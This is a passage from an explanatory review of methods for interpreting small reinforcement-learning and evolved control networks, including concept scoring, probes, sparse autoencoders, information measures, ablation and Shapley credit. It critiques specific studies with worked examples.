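The 3.15 per cent depends on an unusual definition. Clay and colleagues counted a unit as active when the size of its activity exceeded that unit's own average. A unit with an activity of 1 in 95 frames out of 100 and 5 in the other five has an average of 1.2, so it counts as active in only 5 per cent of the frames, although it is never silent. The result shows that most units occasionally burst well above their usual level, but not that the other 248 units are silent. The agent's output layers also receive the activity of those 248 units.

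### Reading a concept from pairs of units

To find out whether the 256 activities distinguish doors from other things, Clay and colleagues developed a method that needs very few labelled images. For "level door", the kind that leads to the next level, it works as follows:

1. Run five images that contain a level door through the trained network and mark the active units for each.
2. Link every pair of units that are active in the same image. An image with 8 active units gives 28 links.
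3. Count how many of the five images contain each link, and keep the ten most frequent.
4. Divide each of these ten counts by their total, so that the resulting weights add up to 1.
5. For a new image, add the weights of the links whose two units are both active. If the sum passes a threshold, report a level door.

The sum in the last step is the evidence for the concept:

$$E(x) = \sum_{(i,j) \in P} w_{ij}\, a_i(x)\, a_j(x)$$

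Here $x$ is the new image, $P$ is the set of ten links and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between units $i$ and $j$. The value of $a_i(x)$ is 1 if unit $i$ is active and 0 if it isn't. In the researchers' worked example, a new image contained six of the ten links, which gave evidence of 0.66. The main tests used a threshold of 0.2.

They tested six concepts, each with 250 images that contained it and 250 that showed other concepts, so guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, they used two other networks with the same layers up to the 256 units. One was an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and reconstruct it, and the other was a classifier trained on labelled objects. They also tried random patterns of active units.

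For all six concepts, the method was more accurate on the agent's activity than on the autoencoder's or the random patterns. Overall, it was about as accurate on the agent as on the classifier. The classifier's own output layer, which had learned from millions of labelled images, was more accurate still. For level doors, the method beat chance on the agent's activity with a single example, even though all the links from one image have the same count, which makes the choice of ten arbitrary.

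The random patterns are a weak control because they are unrelated to the images. Clay and colleagues did not include an untrained network, which might also have distinguished level doors to some extent, since the doors have a conspicuous yellow arrow.

The autoencoder is a better comparison, but the method may disadvantage it because its activity is much denser. If half the units were active in any image, independently of one another, each pair would be active together in a quarter of images. An unrelated image would then have average evidence of 0.25, above the threshold. With 3.15 per cent of units active, a pair would be active together by chance in only 0.1 per cent of images. A dense code could therefore contain as much information about doors and still do badly under this method. This can't be the whole explanation, since the classifier's activity was also dense and the method worked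 well on it.

The agent's two worst concepts were keys and the doors they open. It had learned to use level doors and ordinary doors, but it struggled when it had to fetch a key. Clay and colleagues concluded that its policy had not yet learned these concepts well. This fits the idea that the network represents what the agent can use, but an agent that gets stuck there also has less experience with keys, which could also explain the result. Experimenters could test these explanations by placing keys that open nothing throughout the early levels. If the network's activity still didn't distinguish keys after many encounters, lack of use would be the better explanation.

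A person chooses the example images and the threshold, and the agent never uses the ten links. As a next step, the researchers proposed feeding the extracted concepts back into the agent to help it choose actions. *Development of Few-Shot Learning Capabilities in Artificial Neural Networks* (Clay, Pipa and colleagues, 2024) continued the work on learning from a few labelled examples after an agent has explored a simulated world.

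### One task for mice and networks

In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) gave mice and artificial agents the same task. A mouse used a joystick to steer a small light into the centre of a 10-centimetre arena, and received a drop of water when the light arrived. The agents moved around a simulated arena, receiving their position and velocity as inputs and choosing among 65 actions. The researchers trained four agents for each of 1,620 combinations of network design and training settings, using networks with one to four layers.

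The researchers looked for two kinds of unit. A "value" unit's activity across the arena resembled the map of expected future reward. A "policy" unit's preferred direction matched the direction in which the agent usually moved at the places where that unit was most active. Both matches had to be better than chance. Agents with more units of both kinds tended to perform better, and the proportions rose between 1,600 and 500,000 training steps. This comes close to the comparison with untrained networks that would have helped in the standing-robot study. However, the researchers followed this change in one design, which they had selected partly for its high proportions of value and policy units, so the increase may be larger than is typical.

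Expected reward is highest in the centre of the arena, so many value units could equally well be labelled "close to the centre". To separate the two labels, Suhaimi and colleagues trained agents with a reward ten times as large on one side of the central zone. The units' preferred places shifted toward that side, which a label based only on distance from the centre can't explain. Silencing value or policy units also made the agents perform worse, and silencing more of them had a larger effect. The researchers silenced only units with one of these labels, so the result doesn't show that labelled units mattered more than the others.

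In the recordings from mice, 22.9 per cent of the 5,273 neurons that responded to the light's location matched expected reward. But the researchers calculated that 17.9 per cent would match if the neurons simply preferred places spread evenly over the arena. Nearly four-fifths of the "value" neurons would therefore be expected from location preferences alone. The evidence for policy neurons is stronger, at 17.4 per cent against a chance level of 5.6 per cent. Most neurons involved in the task also responded to a combination of quantities, so a single label would leave out part of what they did.

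Both kinds of neuron were most common in the posterior parietal cortex. When the researchers suppressed activity there, the mice's success rate fell to 77 per cent of normal, while suppressing either of two other regions had no significant effect. The researchers concluded that the mice and the agents had developed similar representations, but said this does not prove that the brain uses the same learning algorithm.

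### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent work with simulated bodies has found patterns more often in movement or whole layers than in single units. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) divides the running of a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" into repeating phases that a person can interpret. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) extended this approach to a four-legged and a two-legged walker and obtained clearer phases than an existing method. Both studies identify the phases from the sequence of states the agent passes through. Someone could find such a rhythm by recording the legs, without access to the network. Like Shibata's "prediction", the phases are therefore good descriptions of the agent's behaviour, but it remains open whether any hidden unit marks them.

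*Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) analyzes the controller of a robot arm with artificial muscles, at the level of the whole network. Several features of the network changed suddenly during training, at about the time its control of the arm became stable. Researchers who compare only an untrained network with a fully trained one would miss such a transition.

Training by reward doesn't always produce units that can be named individually. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) compares two kinds of network on a navigation task. One contained a circuit modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region where some neurons fire only at particular places. Its units developed similar place preferences, which settled during training and shifted when the reward moved. The other was an LSTM, a standard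 recurrent network, whose hidden units developed no such preferences. So whether a single unit can be labelled with a place depends on the network's design as well as the task. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports an intermediate result from a decision task without a body. Training by reward divided a recurrent network into groups of units with different functions. Units within a group excited one another and inhibited other groups, although the designers had not specified these connections.

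Some networks still contain single units with readable roles. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one unit in a network that lands a simulated spacecraft responds when both legs touch the ground. The smallest case is a network in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that plays Pong at expert level with only three active units in one of its layers. The image-processing layers before that layer keep their random starting weights throughout training. Two of the three units, 42 and 47, have clearly different average activity when the agent moves up, moves down or does nothing. Unit 54 has nearly the same average activity for all three actions, but silencing it reduces the score from 19.4 to 7.4.

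The paper explains this by labelling unit 54 a "value encoder", because its activity correlates at 0.516 with the network's estimate of future reward. But unit 42, which the paper assigns mainly to choosing actions, has almost the same correlation, 0.513. The label also can't explain the lost points if the experimenters silenced the unit after training, when the value estimate no longer affects the choice of action. Unit 54 probably influences actions in combination with the other two units. A unit can have the same average activity for every action and still help to decide between them, just as no single input in the 1986 symmetry task was evidence of symmetry. The value estimate also depends on all three units together. A straight line fitted to any one of them explains at most 27 per cent of the variation in the estimate, while a small nonlinear network that takes all three as input explains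 99.3 per cent.

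## Measuring how well a unit matches a human concept

Correlation suits labels that are quantities, such as height. Many labels are instead true-or-false conditions, such as "a leg is touching the ground", or combinations of them, such as "low and falling". Researchers have several ways to score how well a unit or a layer matches such labels, but all of them can give a high score to a label that is wrong or that describes nothing the agent needs.

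### Overlap with true-or-false concepts

*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares units with concepts in networks that land a simulated spacecraft or play blackjack. A concept is a function that equals 1 in states where the concept is true and 0 elsewhere. A unit counts as active when its activity is above zero. The score, known as Jaccard similarity, is the number of states in which the unit is active and the concept is true, divided by the number in which at least one of these holds:

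$$J(A, C) = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of states in which the unit is active and $C$ is the set in which the concept is true.

Suppose that a unit is active in 40 of 100 recorded states, "low" is true in 30, and both hold in 24. At least one then holds in 46 states, so the score is 24/46, or 0.52. If "low or falling" is true in 44 states and the unit is active in 36 of them, the score rises to 36/48, or 0.75. A search program looks for such improvements by joining simple concepts with *and*, *or* and *not*. It keeps the ten best combinations and joins those again, up to a limit of five concepts per formula.

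The researchers sampled 10,000 states for each task and searched for the best formula for units in the second hidden layer. In one spacecraft network, the best formula for unit 19 was "left leg down or right leg down". Unit 5 needed five conditions on horizontal position, sideways speed and tilt, which are hard to sum up in a phrase. Four of the blackjack units appear below, with a comparison that isn't in the study.

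| Unit | Best formula | Score | Score of a unit that is always active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player's total is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 13 | Player's total is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 6 | Player's total is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

A unit that is always active overlaps with a concept wherever the concept is true, so its score equals how often the concept is true. The last column gives that frequency for freshly dealt hands; it would be somewhat different for later hands. Units 17 and 6 have the same score, but only unit 17 scores clearly higher than an always-active unit, which carries no information. Unit 6 may switch off for totals of 9, 10 and 11, or it may just be active nearly all the time. Comparing the states in which it is inactive with those three totals would show which.

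If a unit is active in a fraction $p$ of states and an unrelated concept is true in a fraction $q$, the expected score is about $pq/(p+q-pq)$. That is 0.82 when both fractions are 90 per cent and 0.05 when both are 10 per cent. The researchers left out units that were rarely active but set no upper limit on how often a unit could be active.

The limit of five concepts can also affect a label. A unit that was active for every total up to 10 would need seven terms, from 4 to 10, so the search would have to drop two. Dropping 4 and 5 reduces the match least because those totals are the rarest. Unit 13's label may therefore start at 6 because of the search limit rather than the unit's activity.

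The researchers tested some labels by changing the state. When they changed the player's total from 20 to 14, unit 28 switched off and the agent took a card instead of sticking. This confirms that the unit responds to the total, but the change also altered the input to every other unit, so the test doesn't show what unit 28 contributes. The researchers report no comparison with an untrained network. The player's total is one of only three inputs, and an untrained unit with a large weight on it would also be active above some total. Training better explains why the boundary is at 17, close to where a good player stops taking cards.

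### Scores for compact control networks

Someone has to write the list of concepts before this search can begin. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) wanted concepts that correspond to a robot's strategies, which nobody knows in advance, so in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* they extracted the concepts from the units themselves.

For each unit, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict its activity from variables such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The tree sorts states by up to three successive yes-or-no conditions. One route through a tree was "angle at most −2.18 radians and angular velocity at most 0.69", meaning the pendulum is within about 55 degrees of hanging straight down, on one side, and isn't swinging quickly clockwise. Each route counts as a factor of variation. In research on images, factors of variation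 are properties such as colour and shape, and a network is "disentangled" if it represents them separately.

Wang and colleagues scored disentanglement in three ways. One score is how much a unit's activity varies among states on the same route, where less is better. Another, modularity, is high when each unit carries information about only one route. The third, the mutual information gap, is high when one unit carries much more information about a route than any other unit does:

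$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};P_k) - \tilde I(z_{\text{second}};P_k)}{H(P_k)}$$

There are $K$ routes, and $P_k$ records whether a state is on route $k$. The entropy $H(P_k)$ is the uncertainty about this in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information $I(z;P_k)$ is how much knowing a unit's activity $z$ reduces that uncertainty, also in bits. The tilde marks a correction for overlap between routes. If a route has an entropy of 1 bit, and the best and second-best units reduce it by 0.6 and 0.2 bits, the gap for that route is 0.4.

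The comparison covered six network designs with between 4 and 10 interpreted units, or twice as many in LSTMs. Neural circuit policies, which are sparsely wired networks whose activity follows differential equations, had the largest gap on every task. They scored 0.37 on balancing a pendulum, 0.22 on running with the half-cheetah and 0.39 on driving in a simulator, compared with 0.31, 0.19 and 0.20 for the best of the other designs. The driving networks learned from recorded examples of steering, so only the pendulum and half-cheetah results concern reinforcement learning.

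The lead did not hold on every measure. LSTMs had lower variance on the pendulum and higher modularity in driving. When Wang and colleagues required each route in the pendulum trees to cover at least 20 per cent of the data instead of 10, ordinary fully connected networks had the largest gap, 0.38 against 0.34.

A more basic problem is that the concepts used to score the units are taken from those same units. A large gap means that shallow trees can describe how the units divide up the states, but the agent may not need that division. In one driving network, two units mostly followed the car's speed, and removing either one had almost no effect on the driving.

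Inferring a label from a unit's activity is also harder than inferring the activity from the label. Wang and colleagues trained a second classifier to infer the route from a unit's activity, then checked what percentage of the route's conditions were true. On the pendulum, the average was 47 per cent for neural circuit policies and between 24 and 30 per cent for the other designs. On the half-cheetah, the averages were 59 per cent and roughly 50 per cent. A person who used these labels to infer the robot's state would often be wrong.

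One half-cheetah unit rose and fell with the phases of the gait, as any unit driven by the repeating joint movements would. In a second unit, one range of activity corresponded to tripping and another to flipping forward. Wang and colleagues checked these labels against the reward for forward movement, which they hadn't used to build the trees. The next reward averaged 5.4 after states marked as trips and 6.2 otherwise. After states marked as flips, the reward was higher at first (7.1 against 5.4) but lower by the fourth step (5.0 against 6.7), as one would expect if the body lurches forward and lands badly.

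They also asked ten people to use the labels to predict which of two steering angles a driving network would choose. The participants were right 65 per cent of the time for neural circuit policies and 60 per cent for other designs. Because they could also see the road, and no comparison group went without labels, it is unclear how much the labels helped.

### Probes that give credit to units

A probe can find information that no single unit carries clearly. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) used probes on agents that move through simulated rooms, then traced the probes' predictions back to individual units. Some agents had to find an object and others to reach a given position. Each had a recurrent layer of 512 units.

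A person steered through the rooms, exploring and deliberately bumping into things, and the researchers fed the resulting images to every network, trained or untrained. All the networks therefore received the same input, but the results describe what information the units carry during a person's route, which may include situations the agent rarely encounters.

The probes were sets of decision trees that predicted facts recorded by the simulator, such as whether the target was visible or whether the agent could move forward. The researchers then used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the units. A unit's credit is the average change in the prediction when it is added to the probe, taken over every order in which the units could be added. Suppose a probe estimates the chance that the target is visible as 50 per cent with no units, 70 with only unit A, 50 with only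 unit B and 90 with both. Unit A adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its credit is 30. Unit B adds 0 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its credit is 10, even though it doesn't change the prediction by itself.

In the better object-finding agent, the probe's predictions of whether the way ahead was clear correlated at 0.45 with the truth, well above the correlations for untrained networks. Unit 402 received the most credit and tended to be active when something blocked the way. But in agents that had to reach a position, probes could also predict well from untrained networks which places were reachable. Even when the researchers replaced the position sensor's output with noise, one of the two trained designs did no better than its untrained version. That design included image-processing layers already trained on photographs, which apparently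 supplied enough information.

SHAP can also give credit to the wrong units. When the probe predicted distance from the starting point, the units with the most credit had almost constant activity throughout an episode, so they couldn't have been tracking that changing distance. Dwivedi and colleagues suggested that the probe was combining them with units that tracked the distance to the target. SHAP describes how the probe uses the units, which may be quite different from how the agent uses them.

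### Features from sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose concepts before the analysis. The autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a larger set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie applied one to a network that plays Ms. Pacman. It represented the activity of 512 units using 2,048 features, with at most 50 active at a time. About 80 per cent of the features were never active in 1,000 games, and DuPlessie judged several of the others by eye.

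Feature 55 was active when the player moved left along the bottom of the screen, and it made turning back less likely. Feature 1410 was active when the player was losing its last life. It pushed the joystick up and to the right, but the game ignores the joystick then, so the feature could not affect the score. DuPlessie concluded that the network had learned the concept of losing the last life even though the concept was of no use to it. A simpler explanation is that the frames of the death animation look alike and produce similar activity, which the autoencoder groups together. An untrained network might well yield the same feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

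*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores features against human-defined concepts, such as which shape the agent selected in a game, instead of judging them by eye. But the autoencoder is also trained to predict the agent's choices from its features, so some agreement between features and choices is built in.

### Information that the sensors don't supply

All of these measures can give a high score to a unit that only passes on its input. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure that excludes such cases. They define representation as the information that an agent's internal states $M$ share with the environment $E$ beyond what the sensors $S$ supply:

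$$R = I(E;M\mid S) = H(M\mid S) - H(M\mid E,S)$$

The first entropy is the uncertainty about the internal state when the sensor readings are known. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the state of the environment is known as well.

They tested the measure on a simulated agent that has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Its four on-off sensors have a gap in the middle, so most sensor patterns could come from either size. Suppose the current pattern is equally likely to come from a small or a large block. If the agent saw a clearer pattern earlier and has since kept one unit on for a large block or off for a small one, that unit supplies one bit that the sensors don't, and $R$ is 1. A network without memory would have the same activity for either size, so $R$ would be 0.

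A network without memory scores zero for any concept $E$. Its hidden activity is a fixed function of its current input, $M = g(S)$, so $H(M\mid S) = 0$. The second entropy can't be negative or larger than the first, so it is also zero. Adding random noise to the units leaves the score at zero, provided the noise is unrelated to the environment.

Every unit in the standing robot, blackjack, spacecraft and Ms. Pacman networks therefore scores zero for every label. The robot's height would score zero even if the network had a memory, because the current joint angles already determine the height. Hunger would score above zero in the simulated animal that kept track of it without a hunger sensor.

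To estimate $R$ for a robot with continuous sensors, researchers usually have to sort the readings into bins, which can inflate the score. If joint angles of 41 and 44 degrees fall into the same bin, a hidden unit can still respond differently to them, and it will seem to contain information that the sensors lack. A memoryless network is a good check for this error because its true score is zero. Marstaller and colleagues avoided the problem for their sensors, which were either on or off.

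They evolved their networks over 10,000 generations instead of training them by reward within a lifetime. Half the runs used ordinary artificial neurons, and half used "Markov brains", which are networks of logic gates. They also measured 100,000 random networks of each kind as a baseline. Average $R$ rose during evolution in both kinds of network. Across the 200 final Markov brains, $R$ and performance had a rank correlation of 0.55, but for the neural networks it was −0.10, not significantly different from zero. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) likewise describes $R$ as separate, in principle, from performance.

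The internal states shared more information with the environment's state two steps earlier than with its current state, so a label such as "the block is on the left" may be less accurate than "the block was on the left two steps ago".

### Can recoding count as representation?

$R$ seems too strict a measure, because it implies that no memoryless controller represents anything and that the search for meaningful units in the standing robot could not have succeeded. The hidden units in the 1986 symmetry task also contain no information that the inputs lack, but they put the inputs' information in a form that the output unit can use.

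*The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) distinguishes two senses of "representation". In machine learning, it usually means a transformation of data into a more suitable form. In cognitive science, it means an internal model of the world that goes beyond the senses and can be wrong. The paper uses the second sense, which $R$ is designed to measure. A score of zero therefore rules out information carried over from the past, but the network may still transform its data in a useful way.

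Marstaller and colleagues' comparison with a digital camera supports this reply. They say a camera doesn't represent the scene, first because its sensor completely determines its internal state, and second because that state has no function in pursuing goals of the camera's own. $R$ depends only on the first reason. A trained memoryless controller's internal state is also completely determined by its sensors, but it arguably does have a function in pursuing the controller's own goals, because reward has shaped how the hidden units affect movement.

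To measure recoding, an experimenter could compare how well a weighted sum predicts a concept from the inputs and from the hidden units. A better prediction from the hidden units would show that the layer makes the concept easier to use, although untrained layers can sometimes do this too. Even a large improvement would not show that the output units use the concept. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information that someone can decode from a network and information that the network's later computations use. They recommend changing the information to see whether those computations change as expected.

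### The list of concepts and the number of tries

Even $R$ depends on a person's choice of concepts. The world of falling blocks had 1,600 possible states, which Marstaller and colleagues reduced to four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the block was large. They wrote that this "reveals a bias in what we, the experimenters, believe are salient". Wang and colleagues list a similar limitation, which is that people picked the variables the trees could use. In the spacecraft study, the list covered position, speed, tilt and leg contact but not engine commands or expected reward, so a unit that only drove the main engine would still have received a label about the spacecraft's position or motion.

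A longer list of concepts also produces more chance matches. The blackjack study had 33 simple concepts and 64 units in the layer, which makes 2,112 pairs before any concepts are combined. If none of the pairs were related, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would still flag about 106 of them. Five of the 33 concepts can be joined with *or* in 237,336 ways. The search tries only a small fraction of these, but it returns the best formula it finds for every unit, including units with no good label.

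With 10,000 states, luck is unlikely to produce a score of 0.92, although successive states are similar and so provide less evidence than independent ones. Researchers could choose the formula on one set of games, score it on another and run the same search on untrained networks. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a stricter method, knockoffs, to sparse autoencoder features. The method creates artificial copies that resemble the real features but have no link of their own to the outcome, and keeps only the features that clearly outperform their copies. This limits the expected share of false discoveries, but it can't show that a feature is named correctly.

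### More than one description can fit

Even with perfect data, there may be no single correct list of features. Hu and colleagues argue that several different sets of features can account for the same network activity, so the set found by a sparse autoencoder is not enough to determine the network's mechanisms.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes on the same language models. Larger autoencoders found some features that smaller ones had missed, so the smaller sets were incomplete. But the larger ones also merged simple features into compounds, such as an "Einstein" feature that broke down into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and others. Leask and colleagues illustrate why with objects in three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features, one for each colour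 and shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. Both sets describe the same objects, but training for sparse activity favours the nine. The researchers concluded that the number of features is a subjective choice and should suit the task.

No one has run a comparable test on small agents, and the argument applies less directly to their hidden units, because the number of units is fixed before training and each one is a real part of the computation. The recorded data may still not determine which concept a unit should be labeled with. If two concepts are true in exactly the same recorded states, every overlap score will be the same for both.

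Blackjack unit 28, for example, is labelled "the player's total is 17 to 21", but a good player usually sticks on those totals, so "stick" might fit nearly as well. The search could not have found that label because the concept list contained no actions. A hand of an ace and a six can help distinguish the two labels. The total is 17, but standard play is to take another card, because the ace can count as 1 if the next card is high. If the agent has learned to do this, unit 28 should be active for this hand if it tracks the total, but not if it tracks sticking.

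## Silencing and driving units to test their roles

A unit can match a label in every recorded state and still have no effect on what the agent does. Correlation, overlap and similar scores compare a unit's activity with facts about the body or the game, but they don't measure the unit's outgoing weights. To test whether a unit affects what the agent does, experimenters silence it (ablation) or drive it (stimulation) while the agent is running.

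### A perfect label on an idle unit

In a controller with one hidden layer, each torque is a weighted sum of the hidden units' activities:

$$\tau = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + \dots + v_nh_n + c$$

Here $h_j$ is the activity of unit $j$, $v_j$ is the weight of its connection to this output, and $c$ is a constant. If an experimenter changes the unit's activity from $h_j$ to $h_j'$, the torque changes by

$$\Delta\tau = v_j\,(h_j' - h_j)$$

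Suppose that three of the units in an invented hip controller behave as follows while the robot rises:

| Unit | Activity | Correlation with height | Output weight | Torque lost or gained when silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises from 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.01 | Less than 0.01 N·m |
| B | Varies between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.10 | 40 | Up to 20 N·m |
| C | Stays at 0.8 | Undefined | 10 | 8 N·m |

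Unit A tracks height perfectly but contributes almost no torque. Its largest contribution is roughly a thousandth of the 8.5 newton-metres that hold up the standing robot's leaning torso. Unit B would get a poor score for "height", but the robot depends on it. The real robot has three torques, so a unit is idle only if all three of its output weights are close to zero.

Unit C shows that ablation can mislead too. Silencing it removes 8 newton-metres, and the robot might well fall, yet the unit carries no information because its activity never changes. Holding it at its average of 0.8 instead would have no effect on the robot, since this removes only the variation in a unit's activity, while setting the unit to zero removes its whole contribution. Some of the drop in the Pong network's score after unit 54 was silenced may have come from removing a steady input that the rest of the network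 had adapted to during training. Holding unit 54 at its average and measuring the score again would show how much of the drop this explains.

The formula gives the effect in a single state. By the next time step the body has moved differently, which changes the readings and therefore the activity of every other unit. So it helps to measure both the immediate change in torque on recorded states and the result of a whole attempt.

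### Silencing blocks of units

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) ablated units in policy networks with two hidden layers, the first of 400 units and the second of 300. The agents learned three tasks by reward: swinging up a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum without a cart, and balancing a pole that starts upright on a cart. The researchers set a block of neighbouring units to zero, covering 5 to 90 per cent of a layer, and moved the block along the layer ten units at a time.

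Silencing 120 first-layer units usually lowered the reward in both swing-up tasks but made no difference to balancing, where the agent generally did as well as before even with half the layer silent. Silencing small blocks of second-layer units sharply lowered the reward in the two tasks with a cart, while the pendulum agent lost little on average with up to a third of the layer silent. Meyes and colleagues suggested that the first layer represents how to swing a pole up and the second how to control a cart. However, each task had its own network, so a layer may not do the same job in all three. Balancing may also have survived simply because it is easier.

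Individual units in the cart swing-up network correlated only weakly with the agent's actions, but a weak correlation doesn't show that a unit is unimportant. If an action is the sum of $n$ independent contributions of equal size, each contribution has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the action. For 300 units that is about 0.06, even though together they determine the action completely. Real units are not independent, so this example is only an illustration.

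In the same task, silencing most blocks of 20 first-layer units left both the reward and the pattern of correlations close to normal. When units 100 to 119 were silenced, the agent failed, and the remaining units correlated more strongly with its actions. Meyes and colleagues concluded that success depends on a careful interplay between units. But the failure could equally have caused the change in correlations. Units in the same layer are not connected to one another, so the remaining units' correlations probably changed because the pole was moving differently. Feeding the states from a successful attempt through the damaged network would distinguish between the two explanations. In the pendulum task, strong correlations went with higher rewards, so they are not always a bad sign.

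Some ablations had no effect, which could mean either idle units or backup by others, and a few even raised the reward.

### Command neurons

Silencing single units gave a much clearer result in simulated agents whose weights came from evolution instead of reward learning. In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 2001), each agent had a recurrent network of 15 to 50 neurons and lived for 150 time steps in a walled arena. Poison was spread throughout the arena, but food was only in one corner. Each generation had 100 agents, scored by food eaten minus poison eaten, and evolution ran for 10,000 to 30,000 generations.

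The successful agents explored in straight lines until they found the food, then grazed, turning often to check nearby squares. One neuron controlled the switch between the two behaviours. When the researchers held it active, the agent explored wherever it was, and when they held it silent, the agent grazed. They called it a command neuron, after single cells in crayfish and other animals that set off a whole pattern of behaviour.

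This neuron was usually active outside the food zone and silent inside it. To test whether "outside the food zone" was a good label, the researchers moved the food to the northern wall. In agents with a position sensor, the neuron's activity map stayed in place, and the agents grazed in the old corner and scored close to zero. In agents without a position sensor, the map moved with the food. Their neuron switched off when the agent ate and came back on after an average of 4.74 steps, so "no recent meal" describes it better.

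Clamping the neuron had the same effect in both kinds of agent, so it could not have revealed this difference. Clamping shows what the neuron's activity leads to, but an experimenter has to change the agent's environment to learn what that activity depends on.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then tested their account of the memory by replacing the neuron's activity with a simple rule. The rule switched the neuron off after each meal, then switched it back on with a probability per step of 0.8 if the agent sensed a wall and 0.1 if it did not. With these probabilities, which worked best, the agent scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent using its own neuron. This is a demanding test because a wrong description would have broken the behaviour. The small loss suggests that the real neuron also responds to something the rule leaves out.

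In one agent, the researchers held each neuron between the sensors and the motors at its average value, one at a time. Only holding the command neuron changed the score significantly. The combined, irregular activity of the other neurons turned the command neuron back on, but no single one of them was essential to this. When the researchers put the food in the middle of the arena, some agents still switched between kinds of behaviour but had no single neuron responsible for the switch.

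### Backup units and shared credit

Members of the same group went on to question the practice of removing one neuron at a time. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, concluded that even simple neuronal systems require experiments that damage several elements together. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, applied the game-theory rule behind SHAP, the Shapley value, to the performance of the agent itself:

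$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[F(S_j\cup\{j\}) - F(S_j)\big]$$

As in SHAP, the credit $\phi_j$ is an average over every order of switching on the $n$ units. $S_j$ is the set of units already working when unit $j$ is switched on, and $F$ is how well the agent does with a given set of working units.

Suppose that an agent scores 100 with units A and B both working and 0 with neither. The score could depend on the two units in different ways:

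| How the units work | Loss from silencing A alone | Credit for A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 50 | −100 |
| Both are needed | 100 | 50 | +100 |

When either unit is enough, silencing them one at a time makes both look useless. The Shapley value gives each unit half the credit, but it does the same when both are needed, so it can't distinguish backup from cooperation by itself. The last column distinguishes them by taking the score with both units, subtracting the scores with only A and with only B, and adding the score with neither. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, which continues this work on evolved agents, also measures interactions between elements in addition to their separate contributions.

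The standing robot's 32 units have about 4.3 billion possible combinations of silenced and intact units. Instead of testing them all, an experimenter could silence the units one by one in, for example, 1,000 random orders and average the results. This would take about 32,000 attempts, or 18 hours of simulated movement. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to networks with thousands of outputs, such as the pixels of an image. In a robot, the same approach could measure a unit's contribution to each joint separately, or to rising and standing still separately.

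However, much of this credit comes from tests on badly damaged agents. With half its units silent, the robot would probably fall at once, and a unit's contribution to that fall is weak evidence of what it does in a working network. The credit also measures only how much a unit matters, not what it stands for.

### Evoking movements

Neuroscientists can make a monkey move in particular ways by applying a current to different parts of its motor cortex. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, did something similar with policy networks trained by reward. Their procedure was as follows:

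1. Run the trained agent for five episodes, recording every unit and a set of movement variables, such as speed and turning rate.
2. Divide each recording into short overlapping windows and measure how much of each frequency it contains.
3. For each movement variable, choose the unit whose frequencies match it best.
4. Compare the timing of the two signals to decide whether raising the unit's activity should increase or decrease the variable.
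5. Override the unit's activity with a constant, and adjust its size until the movement appears.

Step 3 picks the unit $z$ with the smallest difference from the movement variable $s$, averaged over the episodes:

$$D(z,s) = \sum_d\sum_\omega \big[P_z(d,\omega) - P_s(d,\omega)\big]^2$$

where $P(d,\omega)$ is the strength of frequency $\omega$ in window $d$. Matching frequencies can't tell a unit that drives a movement from one that merely responds to it. If a leg swings twice a second, its joint readings reach the whole network at that frequency. Stimulation is needed to separate the two.

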